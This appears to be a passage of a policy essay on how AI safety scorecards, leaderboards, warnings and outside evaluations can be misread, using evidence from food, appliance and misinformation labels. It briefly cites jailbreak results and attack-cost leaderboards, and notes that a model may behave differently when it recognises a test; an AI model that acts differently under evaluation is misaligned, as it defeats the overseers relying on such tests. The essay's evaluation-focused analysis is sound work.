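The FDA's grades rated the strength of the scientific evidence. *Dissecting qualified health claims* describes an experiment in which participants listed their thoughts after seeing a report card on a label. Their lists suggested that they used it to judge the product's overall quality more than the strength of the science. This was an easy mistake to make because American shoppers already see "Grade A" on eggs and butter, where it does refer to quality.

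The FDA's 2007 results also suggest that the grade on a health claim affects how people judge the product's quality. Supplements with an A scored 0.58 or 0.95 points higher for quality than a supplement with no health claim, depending on the claim, and those with a B scored 0.39 points higher. Foods with a D scored almost half a point lower. Safety ratings hardly changed, perhaps because people assume that anything on a shop shelf is safe to eat. The FTC's staff were less concerned, because they found no significant differences in quality or safety ratings in the food council's data. This effect on perceived quality is therefore likely but not certain.

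The FDA also tried to counter this by adding a caveat to some labels that the rating "is not a grade for the product's quality, safety, or overall healthfulness". The caveat had no significant effect on any of the participants' ratings. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to putting "this grade is not an endorsement" beside a letter. The FDA planned for as few as 60 people per label, so it could have missed a small effect, but a rater shouldn't count on such a sentence to limit what people infer from a letter grade.

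Readers can easily apply an AI rating to more than it measured. They could take a grade for a company's written safety policy as a grade for the company, or assume that one model's grade applies to the next. More general scales make this mistake easier. A letter grade has the same familiar meaning whatever it measures, whereas "refused 92% of harmful requests" is hard to mistake for a verdict on a company's culture.

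On the food labels, the grade qualified a flattering claim by the seller, whereas a scorecard starts with no such claim. The food-label results therefore apply most directly when a company advertises its own grade.

### A scorecard whose best grade is a C+

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which Anthropic came first with a C+, gives readers three ways to understand the best grade.

Readers may see a C+ as a poor mark. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents it that way in its headline, and also tells readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

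Readers may notice who came first rather than the low grades. The full headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* included both, adding that no firm earned above a C+. A shortened version could lose the grade because the ranking comes first.

Buyers may also take a C+ to be better than no grade, and this reading gets the least attention. The food experiments suggest it is a real danger, since a B or C often made a product look better than the same product with an ungraded claim. A buyer comparing Anthropic with a small developer that isn't in the index may give Anthropic credit for having passed some sort of inspection, although the institute never looked at the other company. A good caveat for this is specific, such as "We graded nine companies. A company that is not listed has not been found better or worse." None of the caveats tested on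 food labels addressed this comparison.

An F is probably harder to misread than the FDA's D, because most people know from school that an F means failure. The FDA's experiments didn't test this, since its scale stopped at D.

Letters also exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, which moved its grade from a C+ to a C. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the summer edition was nine times as large, but both companies got the same letter. The institute prints the scores beside the grades, so careful readers can see this, but people who hear only the letters may think OpenAI got noticeably worse.

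### What happened when Europe stretched its scale

Raters who use fixed grades will also eventually have to decide what to do when most developers reach the top grade. The European Union faced this problem with refrigerators, which its energy label graded from A to G starting in 1995. As refrigerators improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the A. It also raised the minimum standard for sale, so that by 2014 shops could no longer sell new stock below A+. The least efficient refrigerator on the market then had an A+ and a green bar, and the label still showed the lower classes even though they were empty.

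*Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2012) analysed 2,244 choices by German consumers and found that the extra classes above A would make energy efficiency matter less to buyers. *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, from the appliance-efficiency organisation CLASP, describes interviews that also found an A+++ at the top of the scale motivated people less than an A did.

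In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for energy labels, leaving A almost empty to make room for better products. A product rated A+++ on the old scale could get anything from a B to an F on the new one.

Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, tested the rescaled label before it was introduced. They asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine that their refrigerator had broken and to make six choices, each between two new ones. The refrigerators differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old classes, one saw the new classes and one saw both.

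| Label shown | Best and worst classes on offer | Extra amount people would pay for the best over the worst | Estimated market share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A+++ and A+ | €331 | 37% |
| New | B and G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | A+++/B and A+/G | €331 | 37% |

The new label made the best refrigerators much more attractive, even though their grade had dropped from A+++ to B. Faure and colleagues suggest this happened because people could now see how bad the worst ones were. The colours also changed, with the worst class moving from green to red, so the new letters may not explain the whole effect.

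Even with the A left empty, people wanted the B more because it was so far ahead of the G. An AI safety index that gives no company an A but spreads companies from C+ to F may strengthen the leader's position in the same way.

The refrigerator experiment can't show whether people thought a B was good, because they had to pick one of two refrigerators. Most households with a broken refrigerator also have to buy one, but a hospital considering an AI system for patient records can decide not to. It needs to know whether the best system is good enough, and it can't learn that from a scale that only shows how systems compare with each other.

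The group that saw both labels behaved as if the new one weren't there. A rater that changes its scale should therefore switch completely and put any conversion table on a separate page. For the same reason, if too many companies get an A, it should announce a harder test and regrade every company rather than add an A+.

Sales data suggest a smaller effect than the experiment. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) uses data from four countries to estimate how the new labels would have changed purchases in February 2021, the month before they were introduced. Average energy use would have fallen by 2.2% in Germany, 1.9% in Poland, 1.8% in Belgium and 0.7% in France. These figures measure electricity use rather than market share, so they don't directly contradict the experiment, but they suggest that a better scale alone may not change behaviour very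 much.

### Rankings

A ranking compares models with each other, not with a fixed standard. A model may rank first because it is safe or only because the others are worse, and readers cannot tell which from its position. It may also fall several places when new models are added, even if it has not changed. Of the formats discussed here, a bare ranking therefore gives readers the least help in judging whether the "safest" model is safe.

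Most leaderboards add a score, which helps only if readers know which scores are good. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes one that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A reader who assumes that higher is better will mistake the least safe models for the safest.

A combined score also depends on choices that readers can't see in the ranking. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis merges five evaluations into one number, and the order can depend on how much extra weight refusals get. Suppose one invented model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 90%. If refusals count for two-thirds of the score, the more helpful model ranks as safer, by 87 to 83. If they count for four-fifths, which is no less valid a choice, the stricter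 model ranks as safer, by 88 to 86.

Scale Labs handles the same trade-off more openly. Its leaderboard for FORTRESS, a test of which Artificial Analysis uses its own version, ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows a separate score for needless refusals in brackets. Buyers can see when a model came first partly by refusing too much. The second score makes the ranking harder to summarise in a headline, which is arguably an advantage.

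Test conditions can affect the ranking too. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without extra safety filters. This is sensible for imitating an attacker, who would leave the filters off. But a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters will learn less from the ranking than it may think, and would need a note about this next to the chart.

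FAR.AI designed its leaderboard to avoid some of these problems. The scores in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are attack costs in dollars, so people can see that a low figure is bad without knowing how any other model did. FAR.AI also gives only a lower limit, about $14,000, for models whose safeguards held, so two models tie for first place.

Dollar figures still need a caveat. They assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker could probably find far more vulnerabilities. A reader could easily mistake $14,000 for the price of an attack on the open market.

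### Risk levels and averages

Some raters sort products into named levels. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates AI products that children and teenagers use. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes five levels: minimal, low, moderate, high and unacceptable risk.

The risk level depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A negligible harm never counts as more than a low risk, even if it is expected to happen. A severe harm counts as a high risk even if it is unlikely, and as unacceptable if it is any more likely. Researchers apply this to eight principles, such as keeping children safe and using data responsibly, and then use their judgement to choose an overall level.

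The overall level is not an average of the eight results, because averaging would "let strengths in some areas offset failures in life-or-death ones". A severe harm that happens often enough determines that level, however well the product does elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute averages its grades, so a company with a D+ for existential safety can get a C+ overall. If the institute capped each company's overall grade at its existential safety grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for first with a D+, and neither could advertise itself as the outright winner. Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six companies would fail. The drawback is that Meta and Mistral would both get an F, although Meta's overall score was a full point higher. A rater could keep the averages in a second column for readers who want them.

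Named levels have the advantage of describing what readers care about. A parent understands what "high risk" means for a child more directly than what a D means. The weak point is the lenient end of the scale, because "minimal risk" is very close to an endorsement. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that Common Sense Media had given this level to Anthropic's Claude, partly for being clear about its principles and limitations, although Anthropic didn't intend it for anyone under 18.

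Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page now lists Claude's risk level as moderate, ChatGPT 5's as high and Grok's as unacceptable. Claude's move from minimal to moderate could reflect changes in the product, the tests or the standards, and readers can't tell which from the level alone. Those who remember the old rating need to know when and why it changed.

A fixed scale also allows every product to fail. Common Sense Media tested how four major chatbots handle teenagers' mental health and concluded that the risk was unacceptable overall, according to the California School Boards Association's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*. A ranking of the same four would have put one of them first, and some parents would probably have taken that as a recommendation to use it.

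### Minimum standards

A minimum standard is a fixed level that a developer either meets or fails, regardless of how its rivals do. FAR.AI published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its leaderboard. It sets out the kinds of attack that an advanced model should withstand. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but failing it is revealing.

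When a minimum standard is low, passing it is weaker evidence about a model's security than failing it. Suppose that 90% of secure models and 60% of insecure ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is secure by only 1.5, while a fail divides them by 4. Someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be secure should raise that to 60% after a pass or lower it to 20% after a fail.

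Readers will probably take a pass as an endorsement, because it looks so much like a seal of approval. A rater could reduce this problem by replacing "passed" with "no failure found", which is a weaker and more accurate statement. It could go further and publish only the failures, with a list of the models it tested.

How demanding a standard is matters as much as how it is worded. FAR.AI built its standard entirely from defences that developers already use. This is fair because no company can call the standard impossible, and it gives weaker companies a clear list of things to fix. But a standard made this way can't cover problems that no developer has solved, so a company can meet it and still be unprepared for a danger that the whole industry has failed to address.

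Common Sense Media instead bases its strictest thresholds on the harm at stake. For example, a product must currently detect at least 95% of clear statements that a young user is in crisis, a figure chosen with clinical guidance and expert advice. A rater who believes that even the best companies fall far short needs a threshold like this, which every product on the market could fail to meet.

It is difficult to decide where to set a minimum standard. Doctors have experience of teenagers in crisis, but nobody has comparable experience of the worst risks from AI. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. Any minimum standard for extreme risks will therefore rest on the rater's judgement, and the rater should admit this and explain the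 choice.

Minimum standards have more effect when somebody enforces them. Doganoglu and colleagues also simulated a ban on refrigerators in the two lowest classes, F and G. The ban cut average energy use by 9.6% to 15.5%, at least four times as much as the new labels did in any of the four countries. Prices rose by 6.4% to 9.4%, because the ban removed the cheapest models. The researchers replaced the banned refrigerators with imaginary ones in class E, assuming that manufacturers could make them.

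FAR.AI is a nonprofit and can't ban anything, but it suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems. If a government did that, companies would need a pass to sell to it. Many people would then reasonably treat a pass as official approval, and a disclaimer would be very unlikely to change their minds.

### Matching the format to the decision

The right format depends mostly on what the reader has to decide. Readers choosing between suppliers need a comparison, so grades or scores are useful and a simple pass or fail leaves out too much information. A minimum standard is what someone needs when deciding whether to use AI at all for a sensitive job, or whether a company's models are safe enough to allow. A published scorecard will reach both groups.

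The table lists suggestions for what to print beside each format to prevent its most likely misreading. They are inferred from the evidence on food and appliances, so raters should test them on their own readers.

| Format | Likely misreading | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The top model is safe | A line on the chart at the score that the rater considers adequate |
| Letter grades | A graded company is better than an ungraded one | The full scale, including unused grades, and a note on companies not assessed |
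| Named risk levels | "Low risk" applies to every use | The use tested, the date and the reason for any change |
| Minimum standard | Passing means certified | The failures first, then what the standard leaves out |

The most promising change to a scorecard like the Future of Life Institute's is to add a minimum standard above the current grades. The institute already believes that no company is close to adequate safety, but its scale doesn't show where adequate begins. It could choose a grade, perhaps a B, define it by specific practices, and draw a line across the table at that level. Readers would then see that Anthropic ranks first but still falls below the minimum.

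This would show readers the comparison and the verdict in one picture, so a screenshot would include both. The main objection is that the institute's reviewers would have to agree on what counts as adequate. If they can't, the institute could print how many of the seven reviewers judged each company adequate. If no reviewer judged any of the nine companies adequate, every company would show a zero, which readers would be unlikely to mistake for praise.

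## Issuing a warning separately from the rating

A line across a scorecard helps only people who look at the scorecard. To reach others, a rater can issue a separate warning. This is a negative notice that the rater publishes either apart from the rating or beside it in a distinct visual form. For example, the Future of Life Institute could state that "DeepSeek has published no safety framework" in a press release or in a black box next to the company's name.

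People can understand a separate warning without seeing the grades, and a reporter can quote it alone. A caveat such as "these grades rely mostly on public documents" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the grades. A rater can also issue a warning on the day it finds a problem, without waiting for the next edition of its rating.

### Black labels on drinks in Chile

The best-studied warnings of this kind are on food. Since June 2016, Chile has required a black octagon on the front of packaged food and drink that contains added sugar, sodium or saturated fat and exceeds a set limit for one of these or for calories. The octagon contains the words "alto en" ("high in") and the name of whatever is over the limit.

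Taillie, Reyes and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising*, compared what 2,383 urban households bought in the 18 months after the law with a projection of the trend from the 18 months before it. Purchases of drinks over the law's limits were 23.7% below the projection. When Chile raised its tax on high-sugar drinks from 13% to 18% in 2014, purchases of sugary drinks fell by only 3.4% in the first year, according to an evaluation that Taillie and colleagues cite.

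The 23.7% can't be attributed to the label alone. The same law restricted advertising of these products to children and banned their sale in schools, and it applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. The confidence interval, 23.7% to 23.8%, is much too narrow to reflect the main uncertainty, which is whether the old trend would have continued.

Manufacturers also changed their products. Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, found that the sugar Chileans bought in drinks fell by 35% between the period before the law and its second phase, from 17.1 to 11.2 grams per person per day. They then separated the causes:

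| Cause of the fall in sugar (grams per person per day) | First phase, 2016–2018 | Second phase, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New recipes for existing drinks | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| People buying less | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| People switching to other drinks | Smaller part | 1.1 |

Only 14% of the high-sugar drinks that stayed on sale had less sugar in the first phase, and 26% had more. New recipes still made a large difference because some of the drinks that changed were popular. Sehgal and colleagues compare periods without subtracting an earlier trend, so their 35% isn't a measure of the law's effect.

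An AI developer that receives a warning could also fix the problem, but it would need to know what would get the warning lifted. Chile's manufacturers had an exact number to aim for, and Sehgal and colleagues cite evidence that the products that changed were mostly those near the limit. A developer far below an AI rater's standard may decide it isn't worth trying.

The size of the Chilean result probably won't carry over to AI. A shopper can easily pick a different drink next week, while a company that has built its software around one model may need months to replace it.

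### How warnings compare with graded labels

Trials that compare label formats can separate the effect of a label from the effects of the rest of a law. In *Effects of Different Types of Front-of-Pack Labelling Information*, 1,578 Australians used a phone app to scan packaged foods while they shopped. The app showed each person one label format for four weeks, and the researchers scored the healthiness of what that person bought. Purchases were no healthier with star ratings, traffic lights or daily intake guides than with the ordinary table of nutrients. They were slightly healthier, by 0.87 points on the trial's healthiness score, with a format that combined recommendations and warnings.

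This is weak support for warnings. The result only just passed the usual statistical test (p = 0.04), and even if none of the four formats in the trial worked, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least one would pass. People who saw star ratings also didn't make meaningfully less healthy purchases than people who saw warnings.

Graded labels are better than warnings for comparing products. *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers* describes an experiment in which 12,391 people in 12 countries ranked three foods by nutritional quality, before and after seeing one of five labels. The Nutri-Score, a coloured scale from A to E, improved their rankings the most, followed by traffic lights. Warning symbols helped less than either, which is unsurprising because a warning on only one of three foods doesn't show shoppers which of the other two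 is better.

A rater should therefore issue warnings in addition to grades. People choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind need the grades, but a warning is more important for someone about to choose a company with a serious known problem.

### Warnings on false news

Fact-checkers' labels on false news resemble AI ratings more than food labels do in one way, because an outsider judges something that its publisher wants people to believe. Martel and Rand's 2023 review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concluded that such labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, though the size of the effect depends on the label's design.

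Warnings work better when their wording is direct. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that labeling political headlines "Rated false" lowered Americans' belief in them more than "Disputed", the label Facebook was using. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label "False" reduced ratings of a headline's accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 9.3 percentage points, while "AI-generated" reduced them by 2.7. "Concerns have been raised about this developer" is the equivalent of "Disputed", so a rater that has found a failure should state what failed.

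Labels often change beliefs more than behaviour. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warnings on AI-made images lowered belief in the posts by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but lowered willingness to share them by only 0.15 and 0.11. Neither of the labels that Clayton and colleagues tested measurably affected sharing. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises a study of Twitter which found that labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, though well-explained labels could reduce interaction.

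Warnings can work even on readers who distrust the issuer. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found this by combining 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 people. Seals on AI systems, by contrast, raised trust only among people who already trusted the issuer. A little-known AI rater's warnings may therefore have more influence than its praise, though nobody has compared the two directly.

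### What readers infer when there is no warning

Warning people about some items can make the rest look better. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* by asking 5,271 Americans to each judge 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some people saw no labels, while others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The second group believed the labelled headlines less and the unlabelled ones slightly more, including the six that were false.

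The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people chose headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on 12 of 16 false headlines. People were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. When asked afterwards, 38.3% of people thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

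It was reasonable for participants to think better of the unstamped headlines. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. After 12 false headlines were stamped, 16 of the remaining 20 were true, which raised an unstamped headline's chance of being true from 50% to 80%. The same reasoning raised the listed developers without a caveat to 84% in the earlier worked example. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how much the rater has checked.

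Other studies have found mixed evidence for the effect. Clayton and colleagues found no effect on unlabelled headlines, true or false, among 2,994 participants. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect in two studies with 4,976 people. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan did find the effect in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, where they showed 877 German Instagram users six AI-made images, three of them labelled, and six real photographs. In the two experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 people, labelling only some AI images also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

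| Experiment | Change for labelled items | Change for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy (0 to 1) | −0.032 | +0.011 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, sharing of false headlines | −13.7 percentage points | +6.4 percentage points |
| Clayton and colleagues, accuracy | Lower | No measurable change |
| Altay and Gilardi, second study (1 to 6) | −0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
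| Pawelczyk and colleagues, authenticity (0 to 1) | −0.09 | +0.019 |

Altay and Gilardi's null result is compatible with the effect Pennycook and colleagues found. In Altay and Gilardi's second study, the estimated rise for unlabelled headlines was about a third of the label's own effect, though they couldn't distinguish it from zero. Pennycook and colleagues found roughly the same ratio when they combined true and false headlines. The side effect is probably real, and a reasonable guess for planning is that it is a fifth to a third as large as the warning's effect.

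### A scorecard that warns about three developers of nine

Suppose the Future of Life Institute issued warnings about xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with an F. In an invented example, readers' opinion of each of these companies falls by 12 points out of 100, and their opinion of each of the other six rises by a third as much, 4 points. The falls total 36 points and the rises 24, so the average opinion of the nine companies drops by about 1.3 points.

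But readers don't divide their attention equally among nine companies. If only 10% of them were considering one of the three, the average reader's opinion of the company they were considering would *rise* by 2.4 points (90% of 4, minus 10% of 12). More generally, warnings raise the average reader's opinion when:

share of readers considering a warned company < k / (1 + k)

Here k is the rise for the other companies divided by the fall for the warned ones. If k is a third, the average rises when fewer than a quarter of readers were considering a warned company. If k is a fifth, the threshold is a sixth of readers.

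The institute's reviewers consider none of the other six companies adequately safe, so a rise would be undeserved. A warning about three could therefore make the institute's readers less cautious about the companies they are most likely to use.

Grades should limit this side effect, because even without a warning Alibaba Cloud would still have a D- next to its name, whereas an unlabelled headline has nothing beside it to suggest a problem. The effect should be largest among people who read about the three warnings in the news but never see the table. This is untested, because the experiments used items with no grades.

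The institute would also have to decide what triggers a warning. A warning triggered by a specific failure would add information, while one triggered by an F would only repeat the grade. But the companies with that specific failure might not be the ones with an F. If the trigger were the lack of a published safety framework, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek would get warnings, while xAI and Mistral would have an F and no warning. Some readers would probably conclude that an F wasn't so serious.

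### Marking every entry

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones, and knew that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. The side effect disappeared in this group, where people were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps. The share who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

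The remedy has a cost, because people became more willing to share the headlines stamped "TRUE", by about as much as the side effect had raised sharing of unstamped ones. That is fine for a true headline. But an AI rater that marked six companies "safe" would be giving the very endorsement it wanted to avoid. It can mark every entry without doing this if each mark states a finding:

- **Warning:** "This company has published no safety framework."
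- **No warning:** "This company has published a safety framework. We have not confirmed that it follows it."
- **Not assessed:** "We have not checked this company's safety framework."

The wording for companies without a warning is the hardest to get right. "No problems found" would sound like a pass, and "No warning" by itself leaves people to guess how hard the rater looked.

"Not assessed" is a sensible label, but no experiment described here tested it. Pennycook and colleagues left unchecked headlines blank and explained the blank in the instructions, but few scorecard readers would study instructions. A printed label should be at least as clear. It could also hurt small developers that the rater had no time to examine, since people shared unchecked headlines less once they saw others marked "TRUE". The rater should add the reason, because readers should react differently to "not assessed: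 outside this edition" and "not assessed: the company refused access".

A scorecard can't print a row for every developer in the world, so it still needs a note about unlisted companies.

### Official warnings about DeepSeek

The US government has issued prominent warnings about particular AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates models for the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST added that security shortcomings and censorship might endanger developers, consumers and national security.

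Two parts of this warning, a remark by the Commerce Secretary and a test result, were easy to quote alone. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the Secretary had called reliance on the models "dangerous and shortsighted". BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that under jailbreaking (using tricks to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Judging by the evidence on caveats, the test result is the better warning, because buyers learn what went wrong and can judge whether it matters to them.

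CAISI's announcement also combined safety with competition. Low adoption gives a buyer little reason to fear a model, and cost comparisons can reverse. CAISI said in 2025 that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such findings are useful in an evaluation report, but in a security warning they could give readers a reason to buy the model, so the warning should contain only the security finding.

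It is unclear whether the warnings reduced adoption. CAISI reported that use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth came before the warning. Estimating the warning's effect would require the same measure for the following months and a comparison with similar models that had no warning.

Alibaba's models are an imperfect comparison because, if the warning sent some buyers from DeepSeek to Alibaba, the gap between them would overstate how many people gave up Chinese models. New releases and price cuts would make the gap even harder to interpret. NIST also lists a later assessment of a Z.ai model, so the group without a warning may keep shrinking.

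An official warning about a Chinese model may also falsely reassure buyers about American ones. FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards on two American models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A government that warns mainly about foreign products also invites suspicion that it is promoting its own industry. CAISI could reduce both problems by publishing one threshold for compliance with malicious requests and warning about every model that exceeds it, wherever the model was made.

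### Too many warnings

Vague warnings can damage trust in things that deserve it. Clayton and colleagues showed some people a general message about misleading articles before they saw any headlines, and it reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A banner such as "AI companies may overstate their safety" could similarly make readers discount well-documented safeguards along with empty promises.

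A specific warning also becomes less useful if nearly every entry has it. If all nine companies had the same warning, buyers might hesitate to use any AI, but the warning wouldn't help them choose a supplier. A rater that believes all nine are inadequate should state that once, above the table, and keep individual warnings for failures that distinguish one company from another.

Chile's experience suggests that warnings can remain useful even when they are common. Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 51% of products exceeded at least one limit before Chile's labelling law and 44% after its first phase. Shoppers still switched drinks more in the second phase than in the first. But the limits became stricter in 2018, so new labels on familiar drinks may have renewed people's attention.

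### Legal risk

A company is more likely to threaten legal action over a warning such as "this company's safeguards failed" than over a caveat such as "we could not verify every claim", because the warning is a damaging statement of fact about a named business. The risk depends on the country. In England, a publisher that defends a defamation claim by arguing that its statement is true has to prove it, while in the United States a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove the statement false.

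A nonprofit with a small budget may not be able to afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it would win. It can lower the risk by keeping its evidence, asking the company to respond before publication, and limiting the warning to what it found. "On June 3, we found no published safety framework" is easier to defend than "this company ignores safety", and readers learn more from it.

Dating the warning is also fairer to the developer, because a weakness can be fixed in a week while screenshots of the warning may circulate for years. The rater should retest when the developer presents evidence of a fix and announce the result as prominently as it announced the warning.

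### People who see the rating but miss the warning

A warning on its own page may never reach the people who saw the rating, so a weaker caveat beside the grades can undo more of the implied endorsement. As an invented example, suppose 25% of a scorecard's readers also see a warning published elsewhere, and it undoes 90% of the endorsement for those who do. Across all readers, it undoes about 23% of the endorsement. A weaker caveat under the grades, which 80% of readers notice and which undoes 40% of the endorsement for them, undoes 32% overall. If the rater moves the strong warning next to the grades and 80% of readers notice it, it undoes 72%.

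Delay causes a similar loss. According to a leaked 2017 email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers disputed it, while people kept sharing it without a label. A scorecard that comes out twice a year could leave a grade uncorrected for months.

Chile's octagonal warning label reaches shoppers because it is on the front of the package, even though it is separate from the list of nutrients. An AI rater should likewise put its warning in the same table as the company's grade, in a box beside the grade that looks different from it. It should also publish the warning as a separate notice for people who don't open the scorecard, and update the online table the same day.

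## Stating limits in an outside evaluator's report

An evaluation report often contains no grade, so it may have no table where a warning could go. It can still imply an endorsement, because when a developer announces that a well-known outside body tested its new model, many readers assume the model passed.

For most products, it is sensible to infer that "tested" means "passed". Shops don't sell child car seats that failed their crash tests, so a buyer can trust that a seat labelled "crash-tested" passed. This works because somebody can keep a failed product off the market. If a regulator blocks four in five unsafe products and lets all the safe ones through, finding a product on sale multiplies the odds that it is safe by five. But if the tester can't block anything, and the developer would have released the product whatever the result, the odds don't change. METR can't stop a launch, so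 a reader who learns only that METR tested a model before its release learns very little about its safety.

### One evaluation from agreement to publication

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows where a report's limits come from. The evaluation covered only the model's ability to do AI research and development. Anthropic published the text in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. METR (2026) also posted it on its own website on September 1.

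METR worked under an unpaid agreement, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest. However, it discloses on its website that AI companies give it access to models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for.

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of its team that follows this subject. METR added what it knew about trends and earlier models. It then ran a few tests of its own, for which it had 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. One test required the model to do open-ended research and write a report.

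The sentence "METR tested Mythos 5.1" is true, but the tests supplemented information from the company. Most people who read that sentence would wrongly assume that METR's conclusions rested mainly on its tests.

Readers also need to know exactly which model an evaluator examined. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR explained in a forum comment that the version tested was gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that the report should have specified this. OpenAI's system card was clearer. METR handled versions better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two dated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed.

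Even a precisely identified version may be the wrong thing to test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the final version, shortly before release, will miss some of the worst risks. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Much of the danger depends on the controls around a model, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

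The last limit on the Mythos 5.1 evaluation arose after testing ended. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this in a note on independence at the top of its page, before any findings.

### Blocking a report and editing it

Developers had different powers over four of METR's 2026 reports. The earliest, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered several companies in a pilot exercise.

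| METR report | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Withdraw partway through, remove any non-public information about itself, and see a draft a week early, but not veto it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Refuse approval, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Edit the text before METR signed it off |
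| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The power to block reports misleads readers in a different way from the power to edit them. Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 models, of which 50 are sound. It writes favourable reports on 40 of the sound models and 10 of the unsound ones, so 80% of its favourable reports are about sound models.

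Suppose an evaluator writes 50 favourable reports and 50 unfavourable ones, and developers block 40 of the unfavourable ones. The favourable reports are as reliable as before, but the public sees only 10 unfavourable ones and will think the industry is in much better shape than the evaluator does.

Now suppose developers can't block reports but can edit them, and they soften half of the unfavourable ones until they read as favourable. That adds 5 sound models and 20 unsound ones to the favourable group, so only 60% of the models in it are now sound. Every favourable report is now less reliable, including those nobody edited.

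Real editing surely does less damage than in this example, because a reputable evaluator won't sign a text that reverses its conclusion. Still, the example suggests that an evaluator whose clients can edit its reports should state whether any edit changed a finding. An evaluator whose clients can withdraw should publish a list of every evaluation it started, including those that never led to a report.

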